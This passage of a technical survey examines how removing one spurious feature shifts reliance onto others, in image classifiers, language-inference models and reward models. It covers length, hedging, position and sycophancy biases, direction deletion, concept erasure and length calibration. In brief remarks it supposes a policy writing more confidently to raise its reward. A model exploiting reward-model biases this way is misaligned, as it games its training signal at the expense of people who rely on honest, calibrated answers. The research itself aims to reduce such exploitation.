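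They then gave the lipstick classifier hair colour as a second spurious feature, and later removed it. To measure reliance on earrings, they compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy when the earrings feature takes its worst possible value for each photograph. The gap grew from 15.4 points with hair colour to 16.8 without it. Accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick, already the lowest of any group, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Reliance on earrings increased, as the theory predicts, but by much less than the increase from 2/3 to 1 in the worked example.

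## Image and text classifiers with two shortcuts at once

Removing hair colour made the lipstick classifier only slightly more dependent on earrings. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found much larger shifts in image classifiers, using a dataset in which they had planted two spurious features. Researchers who study classifiers usually call a spurious feature a "shortcut" or "cue" when a network uses it.

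### Cars on the wrong background

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car in front of a background scene, with another object to its right. The network has to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan, or country, such as a truck. The background and the object can each also be urban (an alley, a fire hydrant) or country (a forest road, a cow). In training, the background matches the car's type in 95% of images, and so does the object. The two matches are independent for a given type of car, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither matches in 0.25%, which is ten images of each car type. In the test set, all the combinations are equally common.

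The background gap is the difference between accuracy on test images where only the background mismatches and average accuracy with the groups weighted as in training. The object gap is the same measure for images where only the object mismatches, and a third gap covers images where both cues mismatch. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) had an average accuracy of 97.6%. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background mismatched, 11.2 points lower when only the object did, and 69.2 points lower when both did.

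Li and colleagues then tried four refitting methods that require a cue label for each image, but supplied labels for only one of the two cues. Group DRO puts more weight on whichever group the network does worst on. Domain-independent training learns a separate classifier for each value of the cue. Subsampling discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest, and last-layer retraining refits only the final layer on balanced data.

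| Cue with labels | Method | Background gap | Object gap | Gap when both mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | +2.2 | −27.0 | −25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Ordinary training | −15.4 | −11.0 | −68.8 |
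| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | −36.1 | +2.8 | −35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

In all eight cases, the gap for the labelled cue shrank and the gap for the other cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Subsampling with object labels caused the largest increase. It left accuracy on images with a mismatched background at about 33%, which is below chance, so the network was mostly classifying cars by their background. Some of this is probably due to lost data, since balancing the object this way leaves only 800 of the 8,000 training images. Images with two misleading cues were the hardest for the original network, and all eight mitigations improved accuracy on them (last column).

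When both cues are labeled, the same methods narrow both gaps, but subsampling then leaves only 80 images to train on, and average accuracy falls to 71.1%.

Other methods try to guess the cue labels from the mistakes of a briefly trained network. They struggled because the network learns the two cues at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One of these methods, EIIL, cut the background gap to 4.2 points but raised the object gap to 24.7 when guided by the one-pass network. When guided by the two-pass network, it worsened the background gap instead, to 21.5 points, and the object gap was 6.8.

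Some methods avoided this trade-off. Mixup and spectral decoupling, both general-purpose methods, widened neither gap, although Mixup helped only a little. Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did much better. For each known shortcut, it alters the training images in a different way, such as swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate final layer on the altered images. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a test image resembles and weights the final layers accordingly. The gaps fell to 2.1 points for background, 2.7 for object and 5.9 for both, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. However, the developer must know every shortcut in advance.

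Li and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but the evidence is weaker than on UrbanCars. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, and networks learn to use it. Adding a watermark to test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after ordinary training, and by 36 points after training that made texture less informative. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. Most of the other increases were a few percent of the original gap.

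### A gap can widen without a change in weight

These results seem to follow the refitting formula. If the car's type and both cues are coded as +1 or −1, each cue has a correlation of 0.9 with the type, and hence 0.81 with the other cue. A least-squares prediction of the type from the two cues alone gives each a weight of about 0.50. Without the background, the object's weight rises to 0.90, as the formula predicts for positively correlated features.

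In logistic regression, by contrast, a cue that is right 95% of the time contributes $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ to the log-odds whether or not the other cue is in the model, because the cues are independent once the type is known. Logistic shrinkage exactly cancels the weight that the remaining cue inherits when the other is removed.

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to future work. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, still listed the interaction between shortcuts as unknown. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, gives a theory for linear classifiers whose features are independent given the label. In the logistic case, the remaining weights don't change, but accuracy on some groups falls.

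Suppose the network can tell the car's type from its shape 80% of the time, which is worth 1.39 in log-odds. For an urban car whose shape it reads correctly, on a forest road next to a fire hydrant, the total is $1.39 - 2.94 + 2.94 = 1.39$, so the network gets it right. Without the object cue, the total is $1.39 - 2.94 = -1.55$, and the network gets it wrong because the hydrant no longer cancels out the misleading road. The background gap therefore widens even though the weight on background is unchanged. If there is a cow instead of a hydrant, removing the object cue raises the total from $-4.50$ to $-1.55$. In general, removing a cue that points the right way turns a correct answer into a wrong one when the old total was positive but no larger than that cue's contribution. Alavi also proves that accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts, which fits the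 last column of the table.

To test this on a neural network, Alavi trained classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs with four planted cues, such as a coloured border, and made every possible subset of the cues uninformative. When the newly removed cue had favoured the correct answer and another cue was still misleading, accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% had the predicted sign. Subtracting each image's measured cue effect from its score also predicted the size of the changes, with a correlation of 0.85. Groups whose misleading cues had all been removed were predicted to be unaffected, but they lost 8.5 points. In those images the animal itself was hard to recognise, and the classifiers had been relying on the remaining cues to answer correctly.

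A second experiment used photographs of birds, with the background and a watermark as the cues. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed, 85.8% with the watermark cue removed, and 98.2% with both removed.

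The gaps in UrbanCars have the sign that least-squares refitting predicts, but they can't show that the weight on the second cue rose. Similarly, if a developer removes length as a cue, a reward model may start to misrank pairs in which the worse answer sounds more confident, only because length used to favor the better answer in those pairs. Such errors alone don't show that the model's reliance on confidence has changed.

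### Which cue a network turns to

In UrbanCars, the shape of the car fully determines the label, so a network could in principle ignore both shortcuts. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* explains why standard training uses them anyway. Gradient descent on cross-entropy loss tends towards solutions that separate the classes by a large margin, and a shortcut can increase that margin even when the stable feature determines the label.

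Networks are also strongly biased toward simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets where several features each predict the label perfectly. One cut-off on the simple feature separates the two classes, while each complex feature needs several because the classes alternate in five or seven bands along its axis. Networks relied only on the simple feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Scrambling all the complex features did not change the networks' predictions.

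Shah and colleagues then added noise so that the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while every complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks kept relying on the simple feature and reached about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed it from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100%. This resembles the refitting case in which a feature with no weight gains some. The change is an improvement here because the complex features are more predictive than the simple one. If the next simplest feature had been another shortcut, removing the first would have produced a new bias.

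Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, also gave networks several cues that predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks consistently preferred some cues. Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a rule based on a simple cue than one based on a complicated cue, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* separates two properties that determine which features a model uses: how reliably a feature indicates the label, and how easily the network can extract it from the input. The linear model includes only reliability, because it receives every feature as a ready-made number.

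More recent experiments with a small language model measured this preference as a number called feature strength. When the model is trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose, language and content predict the label equally well. When it is then tested on English code or Spanish prose, it classifies by language. The experiments paired 37 features in this way and fitted a strength to each, much like a chess player's Elo rating. In 92% of pairs left out of the fit, the difference in strength correctly predicted which feature a fine-tuned model would follow. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them is likely to learn a correlated feature instead. However, strengths depend on the training method, and for a few pairs, reversing the correlation between the two features changes which one the model follows. The experiments also did not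 remove a feature after training, so using the strengths to predict which shortcut a model would use next would be a guess.

### Editing one feature in text

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To stop models from using shortcuts in this task, researchers have asked people to edit each example just enough to change its label, for instance by replacing "eating" with "drinking". Training on both versions should teach the model which features determine the label, since everything else stays the same. Joshi and He (2021) show in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that this training also teaches the model to ignore genuine features that nobody edited.

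Their argument uses least squares. Let the label be $y = \pm 1$, and let three features each equal $y$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The first two are genuine and the third is spurious. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 1/4. Now add a copy of every example with the label reversed and only the first feature changed to match. The second and third features no longer have any correlation with the label, so their weights fall to zero, and the first feature's weight rises to 1/2. The refitting formula gives the same result if both unedited features count as removed:

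$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The model stops using the spurious feature, as intended, but it also stops using a genuine one. Joshi and He prove that a model trained with the edits can do worse on new data than one trained without them if the edited features carry too little of the genuine signal. Editing both genuine features would give each a weight of 1/3 and leave the spurious one at zero.

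They found the same problem in real data. They sorted people's edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. Training on edits that only insert words, rather than on ordinary examples, raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered it on word replacements from 75.2% to 67.8% and on negations from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases improved accuracy on both word replacements and insertions.

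Joshi and He also found a side effect that the refitting formula does not cover. Sentences containing "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions in the original data, and the edits strengthened this spurious correlation. On test examples with a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. This difference came from the stronger correlation in the training data, not from weight moving over from a removed feature. The edits also made word overlap between the two sentences a stronger sign that one follows from the other, but the test could not show any harm from this because both models scored below 10% on examples designed to expose that shortcut.

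### How far the analogy goes

The labels in these experiments come from facts about the input and do not depend on the shortcuts. In UrbanCars, a truck is labeled a country vehicle whatever the background. The shifts happen because shape is harder to learn than background. But annotators who compare answers may actually prefer longer ones. Classifiers are therefore better evidence about which features are easy for networks to learn than about how a preference for one feature spreads to others.

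Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score, but a policy trained with a KL penalty also depends on the size of score differences.

The larger difference is that nobody optimises the images, so expression has no counterpart here. A policy can write more confidently if that raises its reward, but a classifier that relies more on backgrounds does not add forest roads to the test set.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) came closer to this setting in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*. They planted misleading patterns in the data used to train language models, including preference comparisons. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. Raising the share of affected examples from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, but sometimes left it unchanged or raised it. They measured only task performance, so they would not have noticed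 a shift from one pattern to another.

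## Five reward models after length was curated out, and the removal of single directions

Developers have known for years that reward models favour long answers, and many now curate their preference data to prevent it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured which biases remained in five reward models and then tried to delete them from the models' hidden states. Four of the models are recent. Three of these are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model that is built on DeBERTa and was not trained against length bias.

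### Correct answers that lose for being long

The length test uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because a solution can be made much longer and still be correct. Fein and colleagues had a Llama model solve each problem 100 times and kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, bringing the average to 477 words. Each reward model had to choose between the incorrect solution and one of the correct ones. If length made no difference, the short and long correct solutions would win equally often.

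| Reward model | Concise correct wins | Verbose correct wins | Concise, after deletion | Verbose, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones here, but it picks the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution is the long one. The four newer models are biased toward short solutions. Their accuracy drops by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution is long, so they often score a short incorrect solution above a long correct one.

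Fein and colleagues say that curation against verbosity can cause this. They call it overcorrection, meaning that the reliance has gone past zero to the opposite sign. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled, because the older and newer models also differ in size, architecture and data, and there is no version of a Skywork model trained without the curation.

The newer models don't penalise length everywhere either. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, their scores correlate positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). Those correlations pool answers to different prompts and don't control for quality, so the models could still penalise padding in maths.

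### What balancing the data had done before

Earlier work also got uneven results from curating for length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) discarded pairs from three preference datasets until, for any given difference in length, the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. They then retrained the reward model.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced |
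|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions, human labels) | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD (dialogue, synthetic labels) | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The same procedure pushed the correlation slightly past zero on two datasets and barely moved it on the third. To find out why length bias can survive balancing, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. The difference stayed near zero for most pairs. Where it was large, the scores mostly followed length, including in pairs that the model got wrong. A small number of easy pairs may therefore teach the model to use length even if the dataset as a whole is balanced.

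Policies trained on the balanced rewards gave shorter answers than policies trained on the ordinary rewards. On Stack, answers shrank from 257 tokens to 148, and simulated annotators preferred them 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers shrank from 94 tokens to 82, and annotators preferred them 44% of the time.

A change to the data that did not target length worked better on the reward models. Singhal and colleagues added pairs that rank an answer to the prompt above an answer to a different prompt. This cut the length correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without lowering accuracy.

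Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, applied the same balancing to WebGPT with a different base model. They measured failure rates separately on length-sensitive and length-neutral comparisons, which they distinguished by how the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers compare. Balancing lowered the failure rate on length-neutral comparisons from 64% to 37%, but raised it on length-sensitive ones from 19% to 44%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. Judged by GPT-4o, they beat the ordinary policy's answers in 25% of cases and lost in 45%.

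Bu and colleagues also use the word "overcorrection", and attribute it to treating length as equally irrelevant to every question, even though some questions need long answers. Balancing also discards data, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Neither group measured confidence, formatting or agreement after balancing, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the reward models came to rely more on those features.

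### How to delete a direction

Fein and colleagues did not retrain anything. Their method, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, edits the last hidden state $h$ before the reward model turns it into a score:

1. Write pairs of answers that differ in the targeted feature, such as a verbose and a concise correct solution to the same problem.
2. Run the reward model on both and record the final-layer hidden state at the last token.
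3. Average the states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction $p$.
4. For every new answer, replace $h$ with $h - (p^\top h)\,p$, which has no component along $p$, and compute the score from that.

Before deleting several directions, the method makes them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each direction its components along the earlier ones. Otherwise, the method would delete any overlap twice.

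With the usual linear final layer, the score is $r = u^\top h$ plus a constant, and the edited score is

$$r' = r - (u^\top p)(p^\top h).$$

Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages in step 3. Before the edit, the verbose solutions outscore the concise ones by $u^\top d$ on average. Since $d$ lies entirely along $p$, the edit reduces this score gap to exactly zero. This result is guaranteed for the pairs that define the direction, so the method has to be tested on other answers.

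Removing the length direction mostly closes the gap between concise and verbose solutions for two of the models. The last two columns of the first table show it shrinking from 25.0 to 6.4 points for the AllenAI model and from 13.9 to 3.1 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but only from 7.5 to 5.5 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Equal averages don't guarantee equal win rates. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on removing attributes from embeddings, likewise notes that a linear score can still help to rank members of two groups whose means are identical.

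On RewardBench 2, deleting the direction reduced DeBERTa's correlation with length from 0.61 to 0.07. The correlation rose in the newer models, significantly so for AllenAI's, from 0.37 to 0.44. That is the intended effect if the direction carried a penalty on length, but a developer judging by raw correlation would conclude that the fix had made things worse. In best-of-64 selection on general prompts, deleting the direction improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models.

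### Hedging, answer position, agreement and style

The penalty on hedging is larger and more consistent than the one on length. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" on four question sets. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was direct, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the direct one higher. On the maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher in only 0.7% of cases.

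Deleting the hedging direction brought the accuracy penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It also weakened a preference that Fein and colleagues consider desirable. On maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B answers correctly, the model had always preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one, but after the deletion it did so only 60% of the time. On maths questions it gets wrong, the figure was 51%. The models favour directness more when they are right than when they are wrong, but the deletion removed much of the justified preference along with the unjustified one.

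In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues varied how much of the direction they removed. They added a low, medium or high confidence label to each answer, then correlated the label that the reward model scored highest with whether the model got the question right. Full deletion of the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, full deletion lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged. Full deletion removed useful information that the confidence labels carried in that model.

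The results for answer position vary by model. DeBERTa favours the last option in a list, while the newer models tend to favour the first. On multiple-choice maths questions, deletion cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.6.

Removing a single direction did not fix sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an answer that the user suggests. Fein and colleagues found that, on questions a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, a wrong suggestion led the models to favour the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Deleting the agreement direction reduced this in some settings, but it also made the models benefit less from correct suggestions. On one question set, Skywork-Qwen-8B followed 16.0% of wrong suggestions after the deletion, down from 36.5%, but on questions it would otherwise get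 wrong, it followed only 16.8% of right ones, down from 57.0%. In maths, AllenAI's model followed wrong suggestions more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and right ones much less often (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

The last bias concerns the style of particular language models. For each of ten models, Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

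### Which biases fit in one direction

Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases, because deleting directions reduces them with little apparent harm. They class sycophancy and model style as high-complexity. These labels describe how well the fix works, so Fein and colleagues looked for separate evidence using iterative nullspace projection. This older method trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the classifier's direction from the hidden states, and repeats.

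They measured how well the classifier separates the two groups before and after the first projection, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Bias | AUC before, range over five models | AUC after one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
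| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The evidence is clear for hedging and, except in the smallest Skywork model, for length. But these numbers hardly distinguish style from position. In four of the five models, one projection lowers style to about 0.54, so most of the style information a linear classifier could detect seems to lie along one direction.

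In the sycophancy row, unlike in the other rows, the classifier had to separate agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and it mostly couldn't. This fits the failed deletion well, because if the hidden state represents both kinds of agreement in nearly the same way, no linear edit can remove one and keep the other.

### What else lies along the direction

Fein and colleagues did not measure whether deleting the length direction changes how the reward responds to confidence. None of their experiments deletes the direction for one bias and then tests another, such as the hedging penalty. They do remark that single fixes tend to redirect a bias when spurious features are correlated with quality and with one another.

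Lamparth and colleagues list this projection among the methods that target one feature, but their guarantee that other reliances stay the same applies to subtracting the feature itself. The projection instead subtracts a multiple of $p^\top h$, which can depend on many features, so a cross-effect could arise. If $p^\top h$ rises with confidence when length is held fixed, the projection changes the reliance on confidence.

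Suppose that the hidden state stores length and confidence along two perpendicular axes, and the score puts weights $a$ and $b$ on them. If the contrasting answers differ only in length, $p$ is the length axis and the weight on confidence stays at $b$. Now suppose the developer compares long and short answers from ordinary data, where length and confidence have a correlation of $\rho$. With normally distributed features, the difference in averages points along $(1, \rho)$, because the long answers are also more confident when $\rho$ is positive. Deleting that direction gives the weights

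$$a' = \frac{\rho(a\rho - b)}{1+\rho^2}, \qquad b' = \frac{b - a\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

The table compares this with subtraction and least-squares refitting for $a = b = 1$. It also gives the optimised policy's mean confidence, multiplied by $\beta$, assuming the reference policy's answers have the same correlation.

| Method | Weights on length, confidence at $\rho = 0.5$ | $\beta$ × mean confidence | Weights at $\rho = -0.5$ | $\beta$ × mean confidence |
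|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Subtraction | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0, 1 | 1.0 |
| Refitting | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Deleting the difference in averages | −0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6, 1.2 | 0.9 |

Deletion changes the weight on confidence in the opposite direction to refitting. At $\rho = 0.5$, deletion removes more than half of that weight. At $\rho = -0.5$, it raises that weight by a fifth and leaves most of the weight on length. In both cases the score is then uncorrelated with length, so someone auditing the model by correlation would conclude that deletion had fully succeeded.

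Carefully matched pairs reduce the problem. Fein and colleagues keep the question and the final answer fixed within each pair, but their hedged answer is seven words longer than the direct one, so the hedging direction may partly capture length. Their verbose solutions add explanation as well as words. Even perfectly matched pairs would not be enough if the network stores features along axes that aren't perpendicular. If the length and confidence axes have unit length and the cosine of the angle between them is $c$, deleting the length axis changes the weight on confidence from $b$ to $b - ac$, where $a$ is the original weight on length.

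### Traces in the benchmark results

The closest thing to a measurement of side effects is accuracy on RewardBench 2, which Fein and colleagues used to check that deleting directions does no harm. The table shows these accuracies, and its last column also includes deletion of the confidence-label directions.

| Reward model | Original | Length deleted | Position deleted | Hedging deleted | All deleted |
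|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.2% | 24.3% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

Most changes are under one point. The formal test was lenient because it only ruled out losses of five points or more, and five points is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Accuracy can also stay the same when the scores change greatly in size.

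For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers was 10.68. Deleting the position directions reduced it to 6.94, and deleting the hedging direction reduced it to 7.64. Fein and colleagues interpret the narrowing as the removal of spurious signals that had inflated the scores. That may be right for hedging, but a preference for the first option in a list probably doesn't explain a third of the gap on a benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning. More likely, the position directions also carry something that separates good answers from bad ones in general. Deleting everything but the confidence labels reduced the gap to 5.52. A policy trained at the same $\beta$ would then have roughly half the incentive to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, although the reward model's accuracy is unchanged.

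The same results also show that some of these directions overlap, so deleting one removes part of another. With a linear final layer, the effects of deleting perpendicular directions would add up. Deleting position, hedging and length separately reduces the gap by 3.74, 3.04 and 0.61, or 7.39 in total, but deleting them together reduces it by only 5.16. In another Skywork model, the separate reductions total 23.7, which is more than the original gap of 20.2, and the joint reduction is 15.2. Position and hedging are the most likely pair to overlap, because length contributes so little. These results show a cross-effect on the scores, but not whether the reward model's penalty on hedging grew or shrank when the position direction was deleted.

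### Smaller edits and their limits

Research on concept erasure, which tries to remove a concept such as gender from a network's hidden states, offers a more careful edit. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than guessing if and only if all the concept's groups have the same average hidden state. For two groups, projecting out the difference between their averages achieves this. The deletion used by Fein and colleagues is therefore complete in this sense on the data used to define it, but it usually changes the hidden states more than necessary.

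The method *LEACE* is named after makes the smallest possible edit in mean squared distance. It first rescales the hidden states so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then projects out the concept's direction and undoes the rescaling. For a linear score, this subtracts a multiple of the best linear prediction of the concept, instead of everything that lies along $p$. In the two-feature example, it leaves the weight on confidence at $b$ and gives length a weight of $-b\rho$, the same result as fitting the score on length alone and subtracting the fit. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that simply deleting a steering direction is already the smallest edit if the hidden states have zero mean, equal variance in every direction and no correlations.

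An experiment in *LEACE* shows how much adjusting for correlations can matter. It removes information about parts of speech from every layer of language models and measures how much worse they predict text. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with the smallest edit, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores correlations between features. Deleting random directions had no effect. Some loss is expected because language models use parts of speech to predict text, but much of the damage under the second method must come from other information it removed.

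Removing a direction can even create a bias. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study iterative nullspace projection when the concept is correlated with the task. They prove that a classifier trained to detect the concept can also use task features, even if the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy, because the extra features widen the margin between the classes. The classifier's direction is then tilted toward the task features, and projecting it out mixes the two kinds of feature.

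They tested this on a classifier that detects number words in a sentence and ignores the sentence's length. A good method for removing length should therefore have left the classifier unchanged. When length and label agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop only after several projections. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. With further projections, accuracy fell to chance, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher.

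The proof concerns trained classifiers rather than differences in averages, and Fein and colleagues delete far fewer directions. Still, Kumar and colleagues recommend a check that would suit reward models, which is to apply the deletion to a model that does not use the feature and see whether the model starts using it.

Retraining after an erasure can also bring much of a bias back. *LEACE* removes gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier uses to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognises their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the edited representations. The edit makes the average representations of men and women equal over all biographies, but not within each profession, and the retrained classifier can use the differences that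 remain. A length bias could return in the same way when a reward model's final layer is retrained after a deletion, since the edit doesn't equalise long and short answers separately at each level of quality.

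## A length calibration that passed its test and failed in selection

Deleting a direction requires access to a reward model's hidden states. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead correct the model's scores, using only those scores and the response lengths. Their calibration brings the correlation between length and reward close to zero. But when Lamparth and colleagues used it to choose among answers to the same prompt, the scores of most reward models they tested depended more on length than before.

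### Fitting a curve and subtracting it

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias with locally weighted regression (LOESS), a standard way to draw a smooth curve through a scatterplot:

1. For a response of length $\ell$, find the responses closest to it in length, for instance the nearest third of the dataset.
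2. Fit a straight line of score against length to these neighbours, giving more weight to the closest ones.
3. Take the height of the line at $\ell$ as the value of the curve, $\hat r(\ell)$.
4. Once every response has a value, repeat the fits a few times with less weight on responses whose scores lie far from the curve.
5. Use $r - \hat r(\ell)$ as the new score.

This takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single CPU. The fit does not use the prompt, so a two-line answer about a date and a two-page essay are points in the same scatterplot.

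The method also assumes that the average true reward does not vary with length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for some sets of prompts, such as those that all ask for brevity. They therefore let the user multiply the curve by a constant $\gamma$, which is normally 1.

As in the earlier example with length and confidence, subtracting a fit on length alone removes more than the reward's reliance on length. In the three-feature reward with $a = b = w = 1$, $\rho_{12} = 0.5$, $\rho_{13} = 0.3$ and $\beta = 4$, this subtraction changes the weight on length from 1 to $-0.8$. The optimised policy's answers are on average no longer than the reference policy's, but mean confidence falls from 0.375 to 0.15 and mean quality from 0.325 to 0.19. Subtracting only the reliance on length would have lowered both to 0.25.

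### The original results

Huang and colleagues first tested the calibration on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers. Across 33 reward models, the average size of the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Their benchmark scores rose by an average of 2.93 points, or 3.11 when a fixed length penalty was also applied, and no model lost more than about one point.

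They then used the calibrated scores to train language models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a training pair for direct preference optimization. The table shows the results on AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled win rate statistically adjusts the judge's verdicts for differences in length.

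| Language model and reward model | Win rate, original | Win rate, calibrated | Characters, original | Characters, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

These gains are large, and they come from choosing among answers to the same prompt, so fitting one curve to all prompts is not always harmful. Both reward models strongly favored long answers, so there was a lot of length bias to correct.

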